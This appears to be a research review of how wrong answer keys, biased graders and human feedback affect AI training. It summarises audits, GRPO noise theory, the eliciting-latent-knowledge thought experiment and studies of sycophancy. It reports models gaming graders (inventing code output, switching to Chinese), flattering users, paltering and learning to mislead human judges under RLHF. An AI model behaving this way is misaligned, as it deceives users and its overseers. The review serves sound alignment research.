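Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that the models failed. A model is also marked wrong when its answer is right and the answer key is wrong, so this filter lets nearly every wrong key through.

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answer keys, and a filter removes the questions that models answer in agreement with the key. If the models know the right answer to 80% of the questions, only 190 of the 950 with correct keys remain. Almost all of the 50 with wrong keys remain, because the filter removes one only if the models make the same mistake as the expert. The filter alone therefore raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to about 21%.

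The exam's figures therefore shouldn't be applied to expert labels in general. They are more relevant to a developer who trains mainly on questions its model gets wrong, because selecting those questions raises the share of wrong answer keys in the same way.

The effect also makes wrong keys easier to find. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys among 73 questions, both in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. One key listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. But this search can't find a wrong key if the models make the same mistake.

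### An audit of medical exam questions

In November 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, reported an audit of keys from four medical tests with 3,076 questions in total. The auditor was a model, Claude Opus 5.5. It checked 612 questions, choosing its own answer to each before rating the key. It didn't know how other models had answered. A second reviewer, with instructions to defend the published key, then re-examined each of the 136 questions that the auditor had flagged, and 125 flags stood:

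| Questions | Checked | Wrong key | Outdated key | Equally good alternative | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 |
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 |
| All twelve models solved | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The flagged questions are 20% of the 612 checked. That isn't an error rate for medical keys, because the researchers chose 552 of the 612 questions because models had trouble with them, which makes a faulty key much more likely. The flagged questions are 4% of all 3,076 questions, and those with wrong or outdated keys are less than 1%.

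The true figures could be higher. Nobody audited the 1,076 questions outside these three groups. And although no faults were found in 60 easy questions, as many as 5% of the 1,448 questions that every model solved could still be faulty.

A model used as the auditor may also make the same mistakes as the models being tested. On 94 of the questions that all twelve models missed, at least eight models chose the same answer instead of the key. The audit upheld a flag on 59 of these, and in 45 cases the second reviewer chose the same answer as the models. The keys may well be wrong, but Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that models trained on overlapping web text can share a mistake. They have released the flagged questions for clinicians to review. The closest thing to a human check came from a veterinarian who flagged two keys as apparently wrong while reviewing 50 of an AI grader's verdicts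 for another part of the study.

In 100 of the 125 cases, the audit found that the question was ambiguous or flawed, or that another answer was just as good, rather than that the key was wrong. One of the disputed questions asks whether the Barthel index, a score for how well patients manage everyday tasks, is by itself an adequate measure of how they fare after a stroke. The key is "yes", but all twelve models answered "no". Removing the flagged questions barely changed the ranking of the models, so these faults matter little when comparing models. In training, however, a grader that follows the key gives a defensible alternative a score of zero, just as it would a dangerous falsehood.

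### Confident wording

An answer's style can also mislead the person marking it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had language models write answers in a more or less assertive tone, then compared crowdworkers' error marks with their own. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general and were less likely to spot them in assertive answers.

Length has a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate how likely a model's answer was to be correct. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even though the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

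The participants in these experiments weren't specialists in the subjects they judged. A paediatrician who reads the charming answer recommending aspirin already knows that it is wrong, and its warmth is unlikely to change their mind. But professionals can be as easy to impress as anyone else when the subject is outside their field. In a 1970s experiment, an actor introduced as "Dr Fox" gave a lecture on game theory full of contradictions and invented words. The audiences, which included psychiatrists and psychologists, rated it favourably. This evidence is only suggestive, because they were rating a lecture and not marking claims true or false. Still, they were in a similar position to a labeller who has to judge a specialist answer without knowing the subject, as Google's raters did after they lost the option to skip.

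A confident tone also pushes different labellers in the same direction, so a second labeller with the same gap in knowledge offers little protection.

### Errors that no criterion covers

A dangerous answer can get full marks even when every criterion in the rubric is correct. For example, an answer to the aspirin question could earn all 10 points while recommending ten times the safe dose of paracetamol, because none of the criteria mentions the dose.

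In September 2026, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how often this happens. They used questions from HealthBench and two other medical tests, and the experiment had four steps:

1. OpenAI's o3 model answered each question.
2. Another model inserted one error into the answer, such as a wrong dose, an invented study or an unsupported extra diagnosis, and left the rest unchanged.
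3. A program and a judge model checked that the error was present and could plausibly affect the patient's care.
4. A grader scored both versions with the test's own rubric.

On all three tests, the most common result was a tie, and sometimes the version with the error scored higher. The researchers summarised the results as the share of pairs in which the original won, counting a tie as half a win, so a rubric that scores 0.5 is no better than chance. HealthBench had the highest share, at 0.599. HealthBench Professional, a related test, was close to 0.5, probably in part because it has only about two criteria per question, compared with eleven in HealthBench.

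Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, looked at 117 pairs, with two reviewers for each. In 80% of reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or how the patient was managed. They agreed strongly that this could happen with wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds, which were among the errors the rubrics caught least often.

This is probably because rubric writers can only list what they foresee. A physician can predict that a model might miss an emergency or recommend the wrong treatment, and write a criterion for it, but no one can list every false number or invented study that might appear in an answer. For 10 of the 13 types of error, the original did not win a majority of the HealthBench pairs.

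General criteria such as "the answer is accurate" don't solve this, because they leave the grader to rely on its own knowledge. In a separate experiment with 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers, Farrow and colleagues removed from detailed rubrics the criteria that checked specific facts. Among the hardest pairs, the share that tied rose from 3.6% to 39%.

Because the researchers planted the errors, the study doesn't measure how often real answers contain errors that a rubric misses. The original answers may already have contained errors. An automated check of 380 tied pairs against web searches flagged unsupported claims in 55% of the originals, but nobody established how many of these were false alarms.

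### Labels that go out of date

The paediatricians' label was wrong from the start, because aspirin was already dangerous for some children with flu. Other labels are right at first and become wrong later. In 2020, an expert could correctly have marked "The World Health Organization doesn't recommend any malaria vaccine for widespread use in children" as true. The organisation recommended one in October 2021. A developer that kept training on the old label would then reward a false statement and penalise its correction.

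A correct label can become wrong when new trial results are published, a court changes the law or a public body reverses its advice. The medical audit found only three outdated keys, but exam writers tend to prefer settled knowledge, and a model may lack information about the latest changes. A developer that asks its experts about current treatments should expect more outdated labels.

Studies of medical reversal give a rough idea of how often doctors' shared beliefs about treatment are wrong. A reversal occurs when a good trial finds that an established practice is no better than a simpler or older alternative, or than doing nothing. Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A Decade of Reversal*, reviewed ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) reversed it, 138 (38%) reaffirmed it and the rest were inconclusive.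 Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) found 396 reversals (13%) in just over 3,000 randomised trials from three leading journals.

The 40% and 13% reversal rates don't measure how often medical labels are wrong. They differ largely because the 13% includes trials of new treatments in the total. If we count all 1,344 articles about a medical practice in the earlier study, its rate falls from 40% to 11%. Researchers are also more likely to test a practice they already doubt, and journals may prefer surprising results. Most claims that a labeller sees, such as which organ makes insulin, are not about whether a treatment works, and no one will ever run a trial on them. An expert labelling today also knows about past reversals, so only future ones would make the label wrong. But doctors still use many treatments that no one has tested properly, and neither study counts mistaken beliefs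 about them.

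## How much do wrong labels harm training?

Any large set of expert labels probably contains some wrong ones, so developers need to know how much accuracy a model loses by training on them. Published results range from almost no loss to complete collapse. Most of the experiments use mathematics or programming, because researchers can establish the right answers there, replace some with wrong ones and measure the loss in accuracy.

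### Large gains from wrong answers

The strangest result comes from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, on problems labelled with answers that were meant to be wrong. Each label was the model's own most common answer to the problem, and they kept only the problems where that answer disagreed with the original key. They ran GRPO as usual, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 for any other answer, including the right one.

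Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems. Training with wrong answer keys raised this by 24.1 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct keys. Rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4 points.

The model seems to have learned very little from the labels, so its improvement with wrong labels is not a good reason to stop paying experts. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It got 61% of those answers right and only 28% of the others. Training with wrong labels or random rewards raised the share containing code to about 90% or more, and accuracy rose with it. Making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 percentage points without any training.

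Shao and colleagues suggest two further reasons why wrong answer keys helped. Many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reasoning that led to them was mostly sound. The grader also could reward a response only if it found a final answer in it, which encouraged the model to finish its answers properly.

Llama and OLMo models trained on the same wrong answer keys improved little or got worse. On the 2025 AIME, an American school math competition held after the models' training data ended, training with right keys had a clear advantage over training with wrong ones. In a revised abstract from February 2026, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect any real improvement in ability.

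Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one round of training can change the model, which they think favours the model's existing habits. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests that the model had already seen the test problems. Given 60% of the text of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that studies like Shao's should at least compare the trained model with the same model given a better prompt. None of these explanations gives developers reason to expect wrong labels to teach a model new facts.

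### Checking the wrong answers

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) inspected 20 of the supposedly wrong answer keys that Shao and colleagues had used and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several right answers, but the original key gave only one. In other cases, a program had failed to recognise the right answer in a different format.

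They then checked the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every right answer it could find to each problem, a program and GPT-5 compared the supposedly wrong keys with these lists, and the researchers inspected samples by hand. They removed the 16.4% of keys they judged to be correct, which left 12,769 problems, and found no mistakes in their final sample of 100.

Training the same model on the remaining wrong keys left it 9 points less accurate on MATH-500 than training on right keys. The gap was 10 points on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another American school competition. The model trained on wrong keys did no better than one rewarded only for putting a final answer in a box. The average loss in accuracy grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 when all were.

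Zhu and Kang go a bit too far in calling the earlier findings invalid. On MATH-500, the gap between training on right and wrong keys was 5 points in Shao and colleagues' study and 9 in Zhu and Kang's. Some of that difference may come from the length of training. Shao and colleagues reported results after 300 steps, while Zhu and Kang trained for about 600. Their model's accuracy on wrong keys peaked at around step 200 and then fell. Even after training on the cleaned-up wrong keys, the model was more accurate on its first attempt than it had been before training.

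The results for repeated attempts are stronger evidence against using wrong labels. When the models could try each problem several times, the one trained on wrong keys solved fewer problems than the untrained one, by up to 6.1 points. Training apparently made the model more consistent but stopped it from finding some right answers that it used to find occasionally.

The best evidence that wrong labels do little harm comes from experiments with fewer wrong labels. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also used the model's most common wrong answers as keys. With up to 30% of keys wrong, test results mostly stayed close to those with clean keys. Qwen models tolerated 70% wrong keys in mathematics and science, but Llama models got worse at 50%. On mathematics, Llama earned almost the same reward in training however many keys were wrong, which suggests it was memorising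 the wrong answers.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. A Qwen model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without errors. A Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), reversing all the marks in up to 15% of the groups of answers lowered scores by less than 2 points, but reversing 10% of individual marks lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

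These results conflict less than the titles suggest. Both sets of results suggest that if 5% or 10% of a developer's answer keys are wrong, the loss of average accuracy would be fairly small, at least for a Qwen model in mathematics.

### Human errors in a real dataset

The researchers in these experiments created the errors themselves. Zhu and Kang also studied mistakes that people had made in ordinary work. They took 600 items from the training set of BIRD, a collection of plain-English questions about databases. Each question is paired with a query in the database language SQL that should retrieve the answer. One researcher proposed corrections, a second checked them, and they repeated this until they agreed. Of the 600 items, 372 (62%) needed correction.

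Researchers trained five models on the original items and again on the corrected ones. The models came from several developers and had between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters. The test questions came from a separate part of BIRD, in which another group had corrected 161 of 498 items. Training on the original items lowered accuracy by 5.7% to 12.1% compared with training on the corrected ones.

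This is probably the most relevant experiment for a developer that pays experts, because the errors are real, the models are fairly large and the result doesn't depend on Qwen. But the 62% error rate is much higher than the rates found in most of the audits of expert answer keys. If the loss were proportional to the error rate, the loss from a set with 6% wrong labels would be between half a percent and a little over one percent. The experiment compared only two versions of one small dataset, which isn't enough to test that assumption.

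### Why random errors mostly slow training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out mathematically how much error GRPO can tolerate. Two rates describe the marks on a question:

- true-positive rate (TPR) = the share of true answers that get the mark "true"
- false-positive rate (FPR) = the share of false answers that get the mark "true"

Their index J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is TPR − FPR. It is 1 for perfect marks, 0 for coin flips and −1 for marks that are always wrong.

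Suppose a share p of the model's answers to a question are false. A true answer earns a reward of TPR on average, and a false one earns FPR. The group average is therefore (1 − p) × TPR + p × FPR. GRPO subtracts this average and divides by the group's standard deviation (SD), which gives:

- average advantage of a true answer = p × J / SD
- average advantage of a false answer = −(1 − p) × J / SD

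The gap between them is J / SD. The SD can't be negative, so the sign of J determines which kind of answer training makes more likely.

For example, suppose half of a model's answers are true, and a grader marks 90% of the true answers and 20% of the false ones "true". J is then 0.7, and the average advantage is about +0.70 for true answers and −0.70 for false ones. With perfect marks, these would be +1 and −1. Training still pushes the model towards true answers, but less strongly.

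To find out where this leads, Rad and colleagues calculated how p changes over time:

- change in p per step = −learning rate × (J / SD) × p² × (1 − p)²

The learning rate is the size of each adjustment. One factor of p × (1 − p) reflects how often both kinds of answer are available to compare. The other reflects the fact that a given push moves a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. If J is above 0, p falls towards 0, and the model eventually gives only true answers. If J is below 0, p rises towards 1, and if J is exactly 0, the model drifts. By their estimate, halving J roughly doubles the training needed. All this assumes that the model gives at least an occasional true answer at the start.

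They tested the theory by training a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on about 10,000 Python programming problems. A program ran each solution against a set of tests, and the researchers then reversed some of its verdicts at random. The untrained model solved 12.8% of new problems on its first attempt. These are the results after training:

| J | False solutions marked true | True solutions marked false | Problems solved |
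|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model improved when J was above 0, barely changed at 0 and collapsed just below it, as the theory predicts. The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that marking false answers true does more harm than marking true answers false. One likely reason is that a strict grader rarely rewards a model that is usually wrong, so the SD is small and each reward has more effect.

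Rad and colleagues stopped training after 1,410 steps, when the models with noisy marks were still behind, so their experiment doesn't establish that random errors only slow training. They also show mathematically that with a KL penalty, which many developers use, the model settles at a level of accuracy that depends on J, and further training won't necessarily close the gap. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments with such a penalty and a fixed amount of training, in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

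### Fifty wrong keys in a thousand

A developer can calculate J for one question or for a whole set of labels, and the results may have opposite signs. The following case is a thought experiment that applies Rad and colleagues' formula, not one of their findings. A developer has 1,000 questions with two possible answers each, and 50 of the answer keys (5%) are wrong. If the model is right equally often on questions with right and wrong keys, the rates are:

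| Questions | True answers marked true | False answers marked true | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 with right keys | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 50 with wrong keys | 0% | 100% | −1 |
| All 1,000 | 95% | 5% | 0.9 |

GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same question, so on the 50 miskeyed questions it favours the false answer in every comparison. Suppose the key says that a child with flu can take aspirin, and the model answers "yes" five times and "no" three times. Each dangerous "yes" gets an advantage of +0.77 and each correct "no" gets −1.29. Going by the overall J of 0.9, the developer would miss this and expect training to be slightly slower than with perfect keys but to reach the same result.

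More training would only strengthen the false answers. Taken to its limit, the formula predicts a model that gives true answers to 950 questions and false answers to 50, and scores 100% against the developer's answer key.

If all the keys are right but the grader misjudges 5% of answers at random, the number of wrong marks is about the same. But J is now 0.9 on every question, including the one about aspirin, and the model could eventually learn all 1,000 true answers. Storing an expert's verdict in a key therefore carries a risk, because the grader will repeat any mistake in the key every time the question comes up. If a tired paediatrician instead makes the mistake when marking a single answer, the next correct mark may make up for it.

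The thought experiment treats each question separately, which overstates the harm in mathematics. A model trained on problems with correct answer keys learns methods that also work on problems with wrong keys. That may be why Lv and colleagues' Qwen model tolerated reversed rewards on 40% of questions. Their reversal also rewarded every wrong answer to a question, so training did not favor any particular one.

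The harm also depends on the model's confidence. If the model gives the false answer only 1% of the time, about 8% of groups of eight will contain that answer, and the wrong key will have nothing to reward in the rest. If it gives the false answer half the time, more than 99% of groups will contain both answers. A wrong key therefore does damage fastest on questions where the model is unsure, which are also the questions where a developer most needs experts.

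Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, tested a similar idea. They call a wrong label "active" if the model can produce that answer and "inactive" if it can't. An inactive label gives every answer a reward of 0, so it wastes the question without teaching a falsehood. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 800 mathematics problems, using either strings it was unlikely to write or wrong answers from its own attempts as the false labels. Its average score on six mathematics tests was 24.8% before training and changed as follows:

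| Labels that were wrong | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

When 90% of the labels were wrong and active, the model ended up worse than it started, but when 90% were wrong and inactive, it still improved a good deal, even though only about 80 problems had right labels. However, when Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as keys, their model became less accurate than before training. Perhaps the model could guess enough of these numbers to make them active.

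Expert errors are likely to affect training, because a paediatrician who gets an answer wrong will usually pick a plausible falsehood, and a model that has read the same textbooks will often produce it too.

### Errors that depend on how an answer looks

Labellers can also make mistakes that depend on an answer's wording or form. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such errors by training models on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They added one fault at a time to an otherwise accurate grader.

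In one experiment by Gupta and Joshi, the grader accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The model's final accuracy was 64.3%, compared with 85.6% when it was trained with an accurate grader. When the required word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write Python-like code and make up the output. Answers that began with "Certainly" usually still contained sensible arithmetic, so rewarding them did less damage.

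The grader's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well the models did after training. When the grader accepted answers close to the right one, accuracy stopped improving too early. When it accepted close answers on only one side of the right one, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models did worse. A grader that rejected every answer in English only delayed training, because the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese.

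AI judges may have faults like these. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a model worse, while those with 92% or more improved it. A judge that is right about 81% of true answers and 81% of false ones has a J of 0.62, so the model should have improved if the judge's errors were random. Human experts agree with each other around 81% of the time, but their labels should do much less damage if their disagreements come mostly from occasional slips.

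### Correcting for known error rates

A developer that knows the TPR and FPR can cancel out random errors on average with a method called backward correction. It replaces each reward r with (r − FPR) / J, where J is TPR − FPR. If the TPR is 0.9 and the FPR is 0.2, a mark of "true" becomes 1.14 and a mark of "false" becomes −0.29. True answers then earn 1 on average and false ones 0, as they would with perfect marks. The developer has to apply the correction after GRPO standardises the rewards, because standardising would undo it. The corrected rewards also vary widely when J is small.

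Forward correction needs only the share of true answers that the grader rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the grader wrongly rejected certain formats. With real graders' errors, it raised scores by between 1.2 and 2.8 points.

Neither method can identify the wrong keys. For the 1,000 questions, backward correction would turn every reward of 1 into 1.06 and every reward of 0 into −0.06. On the 50 miskeyed questions, it would therefore push the model about 11% harder towards the falsehood.

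Zhu and Kang tested forward correction on math problems where half the answer keys were wrong, and gave it the true error rate, which a developer wouldn't normally know. They also tried four other modified versions of GRPO. None of the five beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every test, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below a model trained on correct keys. On BIRD, forward correction left models 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than training on corrected data, and it made OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B significantly worse than no correction did. These methods assume that errors don't depend on the question, so they can still be useful for a grader that makes random mistakes, but they aren't suited to a faulty answer key.

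Yang and colleagues tried to replace the wrong labels during training. Their method, Online Label Refinement, tracks the model's most common answer to each problem. It replaces the label with that answer if the answer has become more frequent over time and has been the most common one throughout training so far. The idea is that correct labels on other problems improve the model's reasoning until the right answer becomes the most common on mislabelled problems too.

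With half the labels wrong, the method raised the average score on the six mathematics tests from 35.5% to 41.9% for active errors and from 36.1% to 44.9% for inactive ones. In the run with active errors, its replacement answers were right more than 90% of the time. The method helped much less when 90% of the labels were active errors. The score was then 25.1%, about the same as before any training.

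The theory behind the method assumes that the model initially prefers the right answer to the wrong label. That may often hold in mathematics, but it fails for popular misconceptions. If a model confidently repeats a common myth about a medicine and a specialist marks it false, the method could replace the specialist's correct label with the model's wrong one.

Egashira and colleagues switched to a perfect grader for some of the training steps. Using it once every 10 steps was enough to prevent most of the damage in cases where accuracy had only levelled off. They had to use it every second step to prevent the collapse with "python". An expert who reviews a small sample of answers may therefore help with mild faults but not severe ones.

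### From mathematics to facts

Gupta and Joshi found 46 studies that trained a model, and 44 of them used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. These studies are therefore weak evidence about what happens when a large general-purpose model learns from an expert's mistake about medicine or law.

Wrong labels could do more harm on factual questions than in mathematics. A model that has learned to solve equations can find the right answer to a mislabeled problem, but it can't work out an obscure person's birthday from practice on other questions. The training set may contain nothing else that contradicts a wrong label on such a fact. On the other hand, the damage might be limited to that one fact, whereas rewarding bad reasoning in mathematics could affect many problems. The experiments on mathematics and code can't show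 which effect matters more, or how many times a model must be trained on a wrong label before it learns the falsehood.

Wrong rejections may also do more harm on factual questions if the model can say "I don't know". Under the three-way reward that Wei and colleagues used, answering is better than abstaining only if the answer has more than a 50% chance of being marked "true". Suppose a grader rejects 40% of true answers. An answer that is 80% likely to be right then has only a 48% chance of being marked "true", so the model earns more reward on average by abstaining, as Wei and colleagues' model did under a strict rule-based grader. Rad and colleagues' formula doesn't cover this case, because it has only two marks.

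Gupta and Joshi describe one experiment that is closer to expert labelling, in which AI judges applied medical rubrics. At first, a weak judge passed about 10% of the criteria that an answer failed to meet. As training went on, this judge passed more and more of the criteria, but the share of these new passes that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. The researchers measured errors against a panel of leading AI models, so they would have missed any mistake the whole panel shared.

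A developer could miss the damage if the same experts write the training labels and the test answers, because a model that has learned their mistakes will appear to have improved. Zhu and Kang could measure the harm from BIRD's errors because they had a corrected test.

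## Does the model learn what is true or what the labeller accepts?

Of the developer's 1,000 questions, 50 have wrong keys. A model that always gave the true answer would earn 950 points, while one that always gave the answer the experts would mark true would earn all 1,000. Both strategies produce the same answers on the other 950 questions, so a developer who checked only those couldn't tell which strategy the model had learned.

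The difference matters most on questions that nobody has labelled. A model that has learned to predict paediatricians' verdicts will repeat their mistakes about other medicines, whereas the error from memorising one wrong label about aspirin is limited to aspirin.

### Two strategies, one reward

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation. In their thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond. It predicts what a security camera would show after each series of actions, and carries out the series whose footage people would like best. Some actions would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. To predict that footage correctly, the system's internal calculations must represent the tampering. So the developers add a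 part called the reporter and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", using labels from people who have seen the footage.

Two quite different reporters would do well in this training. A "direct translator" turns the system's internal information about the diamond into an answer. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the footage would say. If an answer that matches the label earns 1 and any other answer earns 0, the rewards are:

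| The claim is | The labeller marks it | Reward for reporting the truth | Reward for predicting the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1 | 1 |
| false | false | 1 | 1 |
| true | false | 0 | 1 |
| false | true | 0 | 1 |

A model never gets more reward for reporting the truth than for predicting the labeller's verdict, and it gets less wherever the labeller is wrong. If a model in 1970 had processed every hospital record in the country and its internal calculations had linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, paediatricians' labels would still have rewarded it for calling aspirin safe.

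Christiano and colleagues think developers could clearly tolerate some errors. If 10,000 examples were enough to train the direct translator, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be acceptable. Audits of expert answer keys have found rates hundreds of times higher than that. Christiano and colleagues worry more, however, about the first two rows of the table, where the strategies tie. Even with perfect labels, training might produce the human simulator because it is simpler. The system might represent the diamond as the contents of millions of points in space. A translator would have to connect all that detail to the word "diamond", whereas a simulator would need only a model of how people interpret a picture.

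They search for any conceivable case in which a training method would fail. Their argument therefore shows that a model could learn to predict its labellers, but not how often this happens, which takes experiments to estimate.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false. If the parent writes "I'm sure aspirin is fine for flu, isn't it?", a sycophantic model says yes. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes research by Sharma and colleagues on one of Anthropic's preference datasets, in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training models to satisfy such preferences sometimes made them less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering.

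Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes the problem worse. In the ideal case, RLHF with a KL penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A biased reward, like a wrong answer key, does the most damage where the model is unsure. Suppose β is 1 and the reward model scores answers that agree with the parent 1 point above answers that correct them. A model that agreed 30% of the time before training will agree 54% of the time afterwards, while one that agreed 1% of the time will agree only 2.7% of the time.

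The reward gap comes from the labellers. To measure their bias, Shapira and colleagues use pairs in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. They average the log-odds that labellers prefer the agreeing answer, log(p / (1 − p)), over all the pairs. If the average is above zero and the Bradley–Terry model fits the labellers' preferences, the reward model will score agreeing answers higher on average. The average can be negative even when labellers prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs. If they prefer it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth because it is obviously dangerous, the average is about −0.09. Gentle training would then make the model slightly less sycophantic.

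To find out how common such gaps are, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, or had the user challenge the model's answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The 30% to 40% figure describes the reward models, not how often a chatbot is sycophantic, because the researchers told the model which kind of answer to write when they measured the gaps.

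True/false labels should help here. A labeller may prefer a supportive answer without believing it, but an expert who judges whether the same answer is true has no reason to reward the support. The labeller may also share the user's mistake, a cause that Shapira and colleagues point to and that expert labels wouldn't remove. A paediatrician in 1970 would have sincerely marked the parent's belief about aspirin true. The researchers suspect that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the question and judges the answers, but they haven't tested this.

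A true/false label can also miss answers that mislead without stating anything false. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF increased the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a set of tasks called Marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (creating a false impression with literally true statements). An expert who checked a paltering answer claim by claim would have to mark every claim true.

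### Three minutes to judge an answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers harder to catch. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models. One read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs.

For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments and another based on users' comparisons of chatbot replies on the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the problem's two easiest tests. They chose this rule because people judging programs in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests each.

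They then paid people to judge the models' work from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The 35 judges of the reading task were experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and had three minutes per answer. Ten students with experience of Python had ten minutes per program. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the judges accepted this share of the wrong answers:

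| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with the reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with the Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges' overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely changed. The judges spent about as long on the later answers as on the earlier ones, so they hadn't become lazier. After training, the reading model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow and that passed the judges' own tests even when it was wrong. When Wen and colleagues used correctness as the reward instead, accuracy rose and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

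*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later ICLR blog post by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, disputes whether this was a fair test of RLHF. They examined the code and found that the training program had cut the passages from about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened examples as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check it. The program also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

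Fluri, Chandna and Carroll repeated the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena preferences. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes, the model learned little beyond guessing, so access to the full passage made a large difference. But accuracy still didn't fall as the reward rose, which suggests that the original result also depended on the older model or on how it answered. They didn't repeat the study with human judges, so we don't know how convincing the new model's remaining errors would have been.

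The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say popular training software commonly shortens texts, and they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because people with little time can't check long documents either. The critics answer that the paper never mentioned this.

The critics are right that we can learn little about well-run RLHF from the experiment, and they accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead. But the original setup resembles some real labelling. Most people need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, and some of Google's raters had no more time than these judges. Together, the two experiments suggest that a model learns to persuade when its reward can't depend on the truth, and mostly learns the right answers when the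 reward can. If a developer hires a cardiologist but allows no time to look anything up, the model may learn to persuade on every question the cardiologist can't answer from memory.

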